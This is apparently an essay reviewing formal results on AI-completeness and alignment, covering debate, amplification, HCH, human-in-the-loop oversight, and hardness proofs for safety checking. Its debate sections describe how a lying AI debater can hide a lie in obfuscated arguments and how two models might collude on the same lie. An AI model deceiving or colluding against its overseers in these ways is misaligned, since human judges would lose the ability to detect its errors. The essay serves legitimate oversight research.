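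Reducing mathematics to chess would require a procedure that encodes a mathematical statement as a series of chess positions, gives them to a chess program and works out from its moves whether the statement has a proof. Chow's definition instead depends on how people built the chess program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied on fast search and on evaluation rules that experts had helped to tune. These methods were little help with original mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and the same learning algorithm, started afresh, also mastered go. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this approach with a language model to prove theorems from mathematics competitions. The method therefore carried over to go and to theorem proving, although the trained chess program can do neither.

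The two definitions can rank problems in opposite orders. Finding a proof of limited length is in NP, so it reduces to chess on boards of any size, which is therefore at least as hard. But Chow thought that first-rate original mathematics might be AI-complete and that chess wasn't. He also conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow reasonably well is AI-complete. He included go, which computers still played badly in 2007.

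Chow's reasons came partly from Othello (also called Reversi). A player who understands mobility, which means keeping many moves available while limiting the opponent's, will easily beat one who doesn't. But Othello seems to have only a few such concepts, and in close endgames the right move often has no intelligible explanation except that it works. Computers surpassed people at the game with only a few ideas and a lot of calculation, and those ideas revealed nothing about how to do mathematics.

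Chow's definition doesn't specify which methods of solving a problem have to carry over. If all of them do, Deep Blue shows that chess isn't AI-complete, and hardly anything else will be, since most tasks have some special-purpose solution. If one is enough, even noughts and crosses is AI-complete, because anyone who could build a human-level intelligence could get it to play the game. Ordinary usage is probably closest to requiring that the *easiest* method carry over. A problem can then gain or lose the label when someone finds an easier way to solve it. A claim of completeness is also much easier to refute than to confirm, since one easy, narrow method is enough to refute it.

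In his Cognitive Medium essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, Michael Nielsen asks what else we could do if we could solve standard problems such as image classification perfectly. He answers that this might not help much even with closely related problems. A perfect image classifier doesn't automatically find the separate objects in a picture, and software that does this for still pictures can lose track of objects from one video frame to the next.

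A reduction can sometimes extend what a solver can do, but it may require an impractical number of calls to the solver. For example, a program could find objects by giving the classifier every rectangular piece of a picture, which is about 250 billion pieces for a picture 1,000 pixels square. The number grows only polynomially with the size of the picture, so the reduction counts as efficient in complexity theory, but few people would want to run it.

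Nielsen gives the example of a program that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. Even if it understands the mathematics, we can't ask it questions or get it to prove theorems, because it only translates. Nielsen therefore doubts that any narrowly defined problem is AI-complete, and sums up the reason as "interface matters". Engineers might be able to reuse parts of the translator in a theorem prover, but a reduction can use only the translator's outputs. Someone could therefore reasonably call translation AI-complete in Chow's sense while agreeing with Nielsen that few other problems reduce to it.

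Šekrst (2020) argues in *AI-Completeness* that solving AI-complete problems need not amount to strong AI, and cites a program that solved the text CAPTCHAs on several websites with 100% accuracy, in about a twentieth of a second each. This example doesn't establish much, because reading distorted text may never have been AI-complete. By definition, a solver for a complete problem gives us a solver for every problem that the human oracle can answer.

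Completeness could still fall short of general intelligence, because each problem needs its own conversion procedure, and the definition requires only that these procedures exist, not that the solver can find them. A person who meets an unfamiliar problem has to work out how it relates to what they know. Šekrst also draws on Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces convincing Chinese replies by following written rules. Completeness concerns only the answers, so even a system that gave the human oracle's answer to every question might not understand any of them.

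Šekrst is more convincing in stressing that practical solutions are often only approximate. People are good at finding short routes through a set of points, for example, even though finding the shortest is extremely hard. But reductions don't always turn a good approximate solution to one problem into a good approximate solution to another. The yes-or-no versions of packing a knapsack and finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network are both NP-complete, so they reduce to each other. A fast program can pack a knapsack to within 1% of the best possible value, but unless P equals NP, no fast program can reliably find a group of mutual friends even 1% as large as the largest one. Šekrst describes a similar limit in question-answering programs that scored over 95% on most of a set of test tasks but couldn't combine more than two facts. Those programs would be useless for a reduction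 that produced questions requiring three facts.

### When a model takes over the human's part

If an AI model M gives the same answers as H and runs in polynomial time, a program can run M instead of questioning H. The class then shrinks to P, where nearly every problem is complete. The change is properly visible only in concrete amounts of work, with the human's work falling to zero and the machine's work rising by the amount needed to run M.

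The substitution is riskier if M only usually agrees with people. If they agree on 99% of typical questions, there is at most a 20% chance that M and the human disagree on any of 20 such questions. But a program's questions often aren't typical. A binary search, for example, soon reaches the borderline cases, where M and the human are most likely to differ. Their average agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether M can replace H in a particular program.

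Perfect agreement may even be impossible under strict conditions. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan find that a system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate, and a human-level system always matches or exceeds what people can do. For example, a program could query M about whether the program itself will ever stop, then run forever if M answers "yes" and stop otherwise. Either answer would be false, so an accurate M has to decline, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts M can work this out and answer "yes", but M can't. This limit is narrow because it doesn't apply to a model that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

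While M still falls short of H, we could redefine the class as the problems that H can solve within a stated budget and M can't. This would be closer to how people use "AI-complete", but the class would change with every new model. It might also have no complete problem, because M's remaining weaknesses could be unrelated and each need a separate fix.

We can check M's multiplication or mathematical proofs without asking anyone's opinion, so we can remove H from the theory once M is good enough. Whether a remark is rude, however, depends on what people think of it. Even if M takes over answering such questions, people still determine which answers are right. Their views can change, so someone has to ask them again to find out whether M is still accurate.

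## How does alignment research already model the human as an oracle?

Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted machine consults a person because it can't finish a task alone. Researchers who study AI oversight use a similar model, but in theirs the person's role is to oversee the machine. These researchers want to know which errors or lies a given pattern of questions would expose.

### Three kinds of human in the loop

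Companies often say that an automated system has a "human in the loop", which can mean almost anything. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort such systems by type of reduction. A person serves as the program's oracle, though their answers don't have to be correct or even consistent. A question counts only if the answer can affect the program's output, apart from stopping it. Their example is a route planner in a car:

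- In **trivial monitoring**, the planner shows the driver one route to accept or reject. The driver can stop the program but can't otherwise influence it.
- In **endpoint action**, the planner offers several routes and the driver's choice is final. This is a many-one reduction.
- In **involved interaction**, the driver and the planner work through the departure time, the stops and the type of road together. This is a Turing reduction.

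European data protection law and the EU's AI Act call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight. Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't meet this standard. They favour involved interaction, partly because each question reveals something about what the program is doing.

The type of reduction doesn't determine how much control a person has, though. If the planner asks 20 yes-or-no questions that it fixed in advance, it could instead list a route for every combination of answers and let the driver choose. This formally turns an involved interaction into an endpoint action, but the driver would have to read through about a million routes.

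Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a list of ways in which oversight fails. The fault can lie in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside circumstances such as bad laws and pressure at work. For example, in March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the person, because Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The formal model would not capture this failure, because an oracle in a proof answers instantly however late the question comes.

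The driver, not Uber, faced the legal consequences. Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off. A long exchange between person and machine leaves a record that helps explain the result, but the exchange also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. The trade-off is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their definitions. Their program is deterministic, so an investigator could rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the output changes. This stops working once the changed answer leads to a new question, because nobody knows how the person would have answered it.

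### Questioning an answerer nobody trusts

Work on "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, starts from the opposite worry, that the machine may be lying, and treats the human's judgement as the standard. Complexity theorists had already developed interactive proofs for situations where a weak checker doesn't trust a powerful answerer. These proofs also served as models of the Turing test.

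Suppose a friend says that two socks, which look identical to you, are different colours. You hold them behind your back, flip a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you did. Someone who can't tell the socks apart will answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. You can therefore become confident that the socks differ without seeing the difference.

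*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs to win debates judged by a human. Both AIs see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which the paper treats as an assumption to test.

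One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose that Alice says there are seven. Bob disputes this, and the rules make Alice split her count between the two halves of the range. Bob picks a half to challenge, and they repeat the process:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
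| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 | 9 |

Alice now has to claim that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 3. Her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so whenever the total is false, at least one half is also false and Bob can challenge it. If her total had been six and she had split it correctly each time, every challenge would have failed. The tree of possible debates has 16 endpoints, one for each number, but the judge checks only one endpoint and four additions. Doubling the range adds just one round, so 1,000 rounds are enough to cover all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, which are too many for anyone to list.

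The same method works for any problem in PSPACE, even if the program that solves it takes exponentially many steps, too many for a judge to follow. Alice states what the program's memory holds halfway through the run, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half until only one step is in dispute, and the judge checks that step. This takes only polynomially many rounds because each round halves the number of steps. Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can compute who would win by searching the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, reusing the same memory.

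Interactive proofs with a single answerer already cover PSPACE, but the proof of this theorem uses the code of the program that defines a correct answer, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem is false in general when the computation can consult a black box, such as the oracle that Fortnow and Sipser built. Debate, which has two answerers, still works because the opponent finds the disputed step and the judge only has to consult the black box about that step.

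Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't.

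### Amplification, HCH and Hubinger's classification

In amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, an AI model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, which makes it more useful for the next round. If this training worked perfectly, the model would answer like a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Alignment researchers call this idealised person HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

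In July 2020, Evan Hubinger compared schemes of this kind in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. The post assumes that the human can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that models and training are as powerful as necessary, and that the human can consult the model during training. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human can follow some strategy under which any model that is optimal for the training objective gives correct answers. Hubinger improved several of the results within weeks, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*:

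| Class | Problems in it | Schemes that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP (or NEXPTIME) | Yes answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
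| R | Solvable by a program that always stops | Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

These are lower limits, so a scheme might do better than its row shows. The first row follows directly, because a perfect copy of a polynomial-time human can solve only what that human can.

In weak HCH, people and their copies exchange ordinary text of limited length. Hubinger's first proof reached PSPACE by having the human write out the program's entire memory, carry out one step and pass the result to a copy, who does the next step. This fails for EXP because the memory can be too large to write down. The later proof has the human ask about one memory cell at a time. A cell's contents after step *i* depend on only a few facts about the memory after step *i* − 1, a property that Cook's proof about satisfiability also relies on. The step number may be enormous, but its digits still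 fit in a question.

The human's instructions in this proof, as printed, contain two slips. Every cell starts blank, so the simulated program never receives its input. When the program overwrites a cell and moves on, the instructions for looking up that cell return the old symbol. Placing the input in memory at the start and returning the new symbol fixes both slips, and the result then holds.

The proofs for the other schemes in the EXP row reuse this strategy. In approval-based amplification, the human scores the model's answer by how close it is to the answer they would have reached with the model's help, so the best-scoring answer is the same as before. Recursive reward modelling trains one model to predict those scores and another to maximise them. Market making trains one model to predict what the human will conclude and another to find arguments that would change the prediction. Because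 the human agrees in advance to consider only certain checkable arguments, the correct answer is the only stable prediction.

Cross-examination lets a debater question separate copies of the opponent. The copies can't coordinate their lies, which helps for much the same reason that two isolated provers can prove more than a single prover can. Strong HCH reaches R by allowing messages to contain pointers to texts of any length, which can contain further pointers. The human can then carry out one step of a program without reading the program's whole memory. Adding pointers raises amplification from EXP to R without making the human any wiser, so a method's high position in the table depends as much on its message format as on anything related to safety.

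One reader objected that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, nobody can build the optimal models that these proofs describe, so safety arguments that rely on optimal play would not apply to real systems. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it would provably find the best policy with unlimited data and compute. The same commenter doubted that P describes human abilities, since people can solve small satisfiability puzzles but can't multiply a trillion numbers together.

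Irving and colleagues had noted a practical difference between debate and amplification that the complexity classes don't show. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate needs only two statements, because Bob wins by naming somewhere better than Alice's choice. Amplification has to compare destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes ten levels for 1,000 destinations.

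### When neither debater can find the lie

Bob can win the prime-counting game only if he knows which half is false, and with large numbers he may have no feasible way to find out. This difficulty had come up in trial debates, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described it as the "obfuscated arguments problem". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with factoring.

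Suppose Alice multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and claims the product is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, without revealing a factor, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to challenge one range, and Alice divides that into ten more. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, Bob can only guess, and after 300 rounds his chance of having found the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The PSPACE theorem still holds, because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and could factor the number.

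Brown-Cohen and colleagues had offered a way round this in 2023. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob picks one step, and the human checks only that one. An honest debater needs little more computing time than the reasoning itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But this works only for questions with a complete argument that people could check given enough patience. Alice can't use the factoring trick, since she would have to list every range down to the individual numbers.

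The method also extends to human judgements that vary at random. If Alice says that three-quarters of people would find a flaw in a certain medical study and Bob disagrees, the judge asks enough people to check whether three-quarters is about right. The number of judgements needed depends on K, which limits how much a small shift in people's answers can change the final result, and not on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the protocol as published needs about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step, though a more careful proof could probably reduce this a great deal.

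*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice computes something with a circuit of a million logic gates and writes down the value at each one. Bob names a gate whose value he says is wrong. The judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its claimed value and its two inputs. The paper proves that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE, and even for problems that also need some "advice" that depends only on that length. This saves the judge's time, but the model again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

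In prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, Bob no longer has to find the lie. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and scores points if she is right. They continue with that subclaim, and a human judgement decides the last round. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can gain little from this, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

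This method also rejects some true arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is "ρ-stable", meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose she argues that most studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. If she argues that a number is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor, a single error could overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. Bob may then defeat her even if the number is prime, so she needs a more stable proof.

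The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong. A revision dated July 2026 explains that the definition of stability had used conditional probabilities of the subclaims, but the proof needs the overall probability of each. The corrected guarantee is still weak in practice. An honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of d rounds, which for ρ = 4 and ten rounds is about one four-millionth of a point. Training would have to respond to differences that small. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice can't use many.

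*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on this by letting Bob object that an argument is too sensitive. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument without knowing which parts are false. If Alice is lying and her case rests on two-thirds of 99 papers, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If the argument has five levels like this, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie, and about 3,100 debates expose it 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 9.5 billion human judgements. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

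The paper also proves a matching lower bound. If every step of an argument has sensitivity ρ, any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs roughly ρ^d judgements to check the argument. To get by with far fewer, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, or Alice would have to find a less sensitive argument.

### From winning strategies to trained models

Even when the honest debater has an efficient winning strategy, training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also cause more mistakes in debate than in ordinary learning, where the learner's error rate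 can approach the rate of false feedback. For any d, there are problems that debaters could learn from a perfect judge with only d mistakes, but where k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

Experiments don't settle whether debate helps when the judge is simply less capable than the debaters. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the favourable results come from tests in which the debaters have reference material that the judge can't see. Debate could do well in those tests just by passing on information. The paper proposes a form of mediation in which the AI experts identify their main disagreement, concede what is right in each other's arguments and narrow the dispute. It tests this on three sets of expert-level questions. Cooperation is risky because, as Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018, two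 models that both gain by agreeing may settle on the same lie.

Hubinger's table therefore shows which questions a scheme could answer if training found optimal play. Hubinger assumes that the model ends up doing exactly what the training objective rewards, and getting a model to do that is a large part of the alignment problem.

The proofs behind the table use reductions. Irving and colleagues convert every problem in PSPACE into a debate, and a program can work out who wins a debate under optimal play with polynomial memory, so deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete. This result about computation doesn't provide a procedure for turning a perfect debater into a system that stops when told, or for turning such a system into one that acts on human values.

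## Which alignment problems have been stated as formal problems, and what was proved?

Several recent papers state parts of alignment as formal problems and claim to prove limits on solving them. Most of these problems concern whether anyone can verify that nothing is wrong with an AI system or the rules it is supposed to follow. Some of the theorems don't hold, and those that do often establish less than their papers conclude.

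### Checking any program at all

The broadest result is that no program can check every possible AI system for alignment. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, derive this from Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

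The proof reduces the halting problem to checking alignment. Given any program P, we build an AI system that runs P and, if P halts, does something misaligned. If running forever without acting counts as aligned, the system is aligned exactly when P never halts. A perfect alignment checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

This proof is sound, but it covers arbitrary programs, and developers can choose which kinds of program to deploy. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and designing every system to always halt. The first suggestion works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined, and operations that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

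Checking whether a system is safe on every input is undecidable even if the system always halts. For any program P, we can build a system that reads a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs "unsafe" if P has stopped by then and "safe" if it hasn't. This system always halts, but it is safe on every input exactly when P never stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. If we also limit the length of the inputs, a checker can in principle try them all.

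### Asking a system about itself

Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem about accurate, trusted systems from whether a program stops to whether it is safe. The program in the proof now runs model A to check whether the program itself is harmless, and does something harmful only if A outputs "harmless". As before, an accurate A has to abstain, although anyone who trusts A can work out that the program does no harm. The theorem assumes that A always finishes and does nothing harmful while it runs.

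They also prove a version with a time limit, which matters because real programs have deadlines. Suppose a program asks A whether it will still be running after a billion steps, stops if A says yes, and otherwise runs forever. If A answers well before the billionth step, both "yes" and "no" are false. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program runs past the limit, but A can't safely say so until almost a billion steps have passed.

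Another theorem covers systems that give probabilities. If a system always finishes, and whenever it states a probability it is within 0.25 of the true one, then there is a program that stops at least 99% of the time and on which the system must abstain. This accuracy requirement is stricter than ordinary calibration because the probability has to be nearly right for each program separately. Ordinary calibration only concerns averages. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

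The main argument holds, but "human-level" plays a smaller part in it than the title suggests. Another AI system that assumed A was accurate could find the same short proof. The advantage belongs to anyone the question isn't about, and people can be in A's position too. If Alice never says anything false, and a program stops unless she says it will, Bob can say that it will stop but Alice can't. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition also puts a system below human level if there is even one problem that a person can provably solve and the system never can. Their notion of accuracy is also quite different from safety, since a system that declines every question is accurate, and so is one that gives correct instructions for making a poison.

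### Checking every input

If inputs have a maximum length, safety can be checked, and the question is how long the check takes. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a policy, a rule that gives an output for each input, is safe on every input.

A tiny case shows why. A controller reads two switches, a and b, and outputs "unsafe" only when all three of these conditions hold:

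| a | b | a or b is on | a is off or b is on | b is off | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | yes | yes | safe |
| off | on | yes | yes | no | safe |
| on | off | yes | no | yes | safe |
| on | on | yes | yes | no | safe |

The controller is never unsafe because no setting of the switches satisfies all three conditions. Asking whether the controller is always safe is therefore the same as asking whether the formula is unsatisfiable. If we delete the last condition, the formula becomes satisfiable and the controller is unsafe whenever b is on. With 100 switches, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows. We could also build a circuit that takes a filled-in grid as input and outputs "unsafe" exactly when the grid completes a given Sudoku. That circuit is always safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

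Yao's reduction is a mirror image of this one and starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula is true for every choice of values. Deciding whether a policy is safe is in coNP because a single input that produces an unsafe output proves that the policy isn't safe. But this requires a program that can quickly recognise an unsafe output, so the definition of "unsafe" has to be supplied with the problem, and much of alignment consists of finding that definition.

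The theorem holds, although it concerns the worst case, and many particular policies are easy to check. The proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. Such a tolerance allows no failures, because a policy that ever fails does so on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs. Yao also maintains that the barrier remains at realistic error rates, such as one failure in a billion. That rate is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can then try all of the inputs, at most 537 million.

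A different construction would extend the hardness to larger tolerances. We could build a policy that fails on exactly as many inputs as the tolerance allows, then attach the formula's circuit on a separate set of inputs, where a single failure would exceed the tolerance. The checker would then have to detect one extra failure among an enormous number, a difference that hardly matters in practice. If a policy fails on more than one random input in a billion, three billion random tests will find a failure at least 95% of the time. Yao's best reply is that a capable system, or someone attacking it, may search for the rare bad input, and random tests offer little protection against that.

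Yao presents coNP-completeness as one of five "pillars" meant to show that making machine learning safe is logically impossible. Other parts of this case fail. One theorem is meant to show that safe policies make up a zero share of all policies, even when some error is allowed. Its proof assumes that every policy that meets a loose standard also meets a stricter one, which is backwards. In the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Another theorem states that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always safely refuses is a counterexample, because the theorem doesn't require techniques to keep a system useful.

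### Checking that the rules fit together

A system that follows rules written in ordinary language has to decide what they mean. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, models this as choosing a meaning for each ambiguous term, and gives an example with three rules:

| Rule | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | Do what users ask | Serve users' best interests |
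| Be honest | Say nothing false | Correct people's misconceptions |
| Protect privacy | Share no data with outsiders | Keep no record of conversations |

Constraints rule out some combinations of readings. In Young's example, doing what users ask requires a record of the conversation, so it can't be combined with the reading that forbids records. Correcting misconceptions may go against what users ask for, so it requires the "best interests" reading. The problem is to decide whether any combination satisfies every constraint.

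Young reduces a restricted form of satisfiability to this problem. In that form, each clause of the formula is true when at least one of three conditions holds. Every variable becomes an ambiguous term whose two meanings stand for true and false, and every clause becomes a constraint. A consistent reading of the rules then corresponds to a choice of values that makes the formula true. Since a program can quickly check a proposed reading, the problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete.

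The proof is correct, but the term "self-verification" overstates the result. The self-verifying statement is only that some consistent reading exists, and the proof doesn't need the self-reference. In the example, five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints, and some of these allow the system to record conversations while others don't, so a system could pass this check with a reading its designers never intended.

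Young notes this gap and defines a stricter problem, which is to decide whether at least one consistent reading exists and whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. Young conjectures that this problem is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition. The conjecture is true and has a short proof. Given two Sudoku puzzles of any size, deciding whether the first has a completion and the second has none is DP-complete. We write constraints that require a completion of the first puzzle and allow one safety term to take its second meaning only alongside a completion of the second puzzle. A consistent reading exists exactly when the first puzzle has a completion, and all such readings agree on the safety term exactly when the second has none.

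Young also proposes a test that treats a quick response to complex rules as proof that a system hasn't fully verified its reading of them. This doesn't follow, because NP-completeness alone sets no minimum time. Thirty terms with two possible meanings each have about a billion combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Developers could also check a fixed set of rules once, before release. Young's more useful advice is to write every rule in the form "if these conditions hold, this meaning applies", so that a program can work through them in order without searching.

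### Reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures how much people and machines have to communicate. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score. Every agent has some private information about the state. The agents exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. The model does not assign the problem a complexity class, because it counts messages and, in its basic form, puts no limit on the agents' computation.

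Nayebi states a worst-case lower bound of order MN² log(1/ε) bits. For one person, one AI system and one objective, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the argument shows that an agent must send about six bits. For 1,000 objectives, that is about 6,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

The argument for the N² factor in an earlier version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), doesn't work because it counts bits separately for each pair of agents, when one message can serve many pairs. In the example it uses, each agent holds a private number, and all of them have to agree on a scaled total. Adding up about six bits for every pair gives about 28,000 bits for 100 agents. But if every agent sends a rounded number to one agent, who adds them up and sends back the total, a little over 3,000 bits are enough. The number of bits needed in this example grows roughly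 in proportion to N.

Nayebi concludes from the lower bound that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. But the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, which complexity theorists normally consider tractable. It becomes unmanageable if the number of separate values is astronomical, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective. The size of the state space may be a more serious obstacle. Nayebi proves that the agents can always reach agreement, but the number of messages guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to the number of states, and 100 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe about 10³⁰ states. Nayebi also gives a lower bound that grows this way, but only for agents who use a particular method to arrive at shared starting beliefs and whose messages each shift beliefs by a limited amount.

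All the agents in this model use the same scoring functions. The model can represent differences in what they want only as uncertainty about the state, for instance by treating what a person wants as one of the facts about the world. The agents also report honestly, and the model does not require an AI system to act on what it has agreed.

The lower-bound proof also gives each objective a separate set of private numbers, so agreement on one does not help with the next. Nayebi's hard case is therefore nearly the reverse of alignment-completeness, where solving one problem would lead to solutions for the rest.

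*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that training on human feedback can't closely represent diverse values, resist attacks and stay computationally feasible all at once, because the computation required grows too fast.

### Complete for coNP, complete for alignment

Yao's theorem means that every problem in coNP reduces to safety checking. We could use a perfect safety checker to find out whether a Sudoku has no completion or whether two logic circuits always give the same output, but not to find out what people value.

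Suppose an AI system proposes to drain a marsh for housing, and we want to know whether the town's residents would endorse the result. The checker needs a policy with some of its outputs marked "unsafe", so we would first need a program that recognises outcomes the residents would reject. If we had that program, we could run it on the marsh plan directly, and the checker would only help us search through many plans for a bad one. The question about the residents isn't known to be in coNP, because that would require a program that can check, without consulting them, a proof that they would reject the result. The completeness theorem therefore gives no way to reduce the question to safety checking.

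Deciding whether two logic circuits always give the same output is also coNP-complete, so this problem and Yao's reduce to each other. Being coNP-complete therefore can't be enough to make safety checking alignment-complete, because comparing circuits would then be alignment-complete too, and a perfect circuit-comparison tool for chip designers would give us an AI that acts on human values. Young's result has the same limit. A fast method for NP-complete problems would make both Yao's problem and Young's easy, but developers would still have to decide what counts as unsafe and which reading of a rule they meant.

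A problem could also be alignment-complete without being hard for coNP. One example might be the problem of determining which of two outcomes people would endorse, when each outcome is described in at most a page. This problem has only finitely many instances, so complexity theorists would count it as easy, but the answers might still contain most of what an AI system would need to know about human values.

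## How could alignment-completeness be defined with these tools?

### Two labels from the forums

People who write about alignment online have modeled two labels on "AI-complete". The older one is "FAI-complete", where FAI stands for "friendly AI", an early name for a powerful AI that acts on human values. *Fai-Complete*, a wiki entry last edited in January 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, calls a problem FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating friendly AI. The entry says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, considers every safe design for a superintelligence FAI-complete. Its three examples are an oracle AI, which only answers questions; a tool AI, which works like a calculator and makes no decisions of its own; and a nanny AI, which is just powerful enough to stop anyone from building something more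 dangerous.

Each example rests on a different kind of argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, pointed out that anyone with an oracle AI could ask it "What should I do?" If it answers correctly, they can follow its advice and get what a friendly AI would have given them. This is a many-one reduction, and it works as long as the oracle has to answer that question correctly, so it wouldn't work with an oracle AI that answers only questions about chemistry.

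The argument about tool AI is that such a system has to decide how much computing power to use and how to present its answers, and could choose disastrously in many ways. Like Shapiro's argument about language, it doesn't include a reduction. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon claimed that building a nanny AI could require solving every problem that must be solved to build friendly AI. Their claim is about the work of building a nanny AI, so it could be true even if the finished system were useless as a component of anything else.

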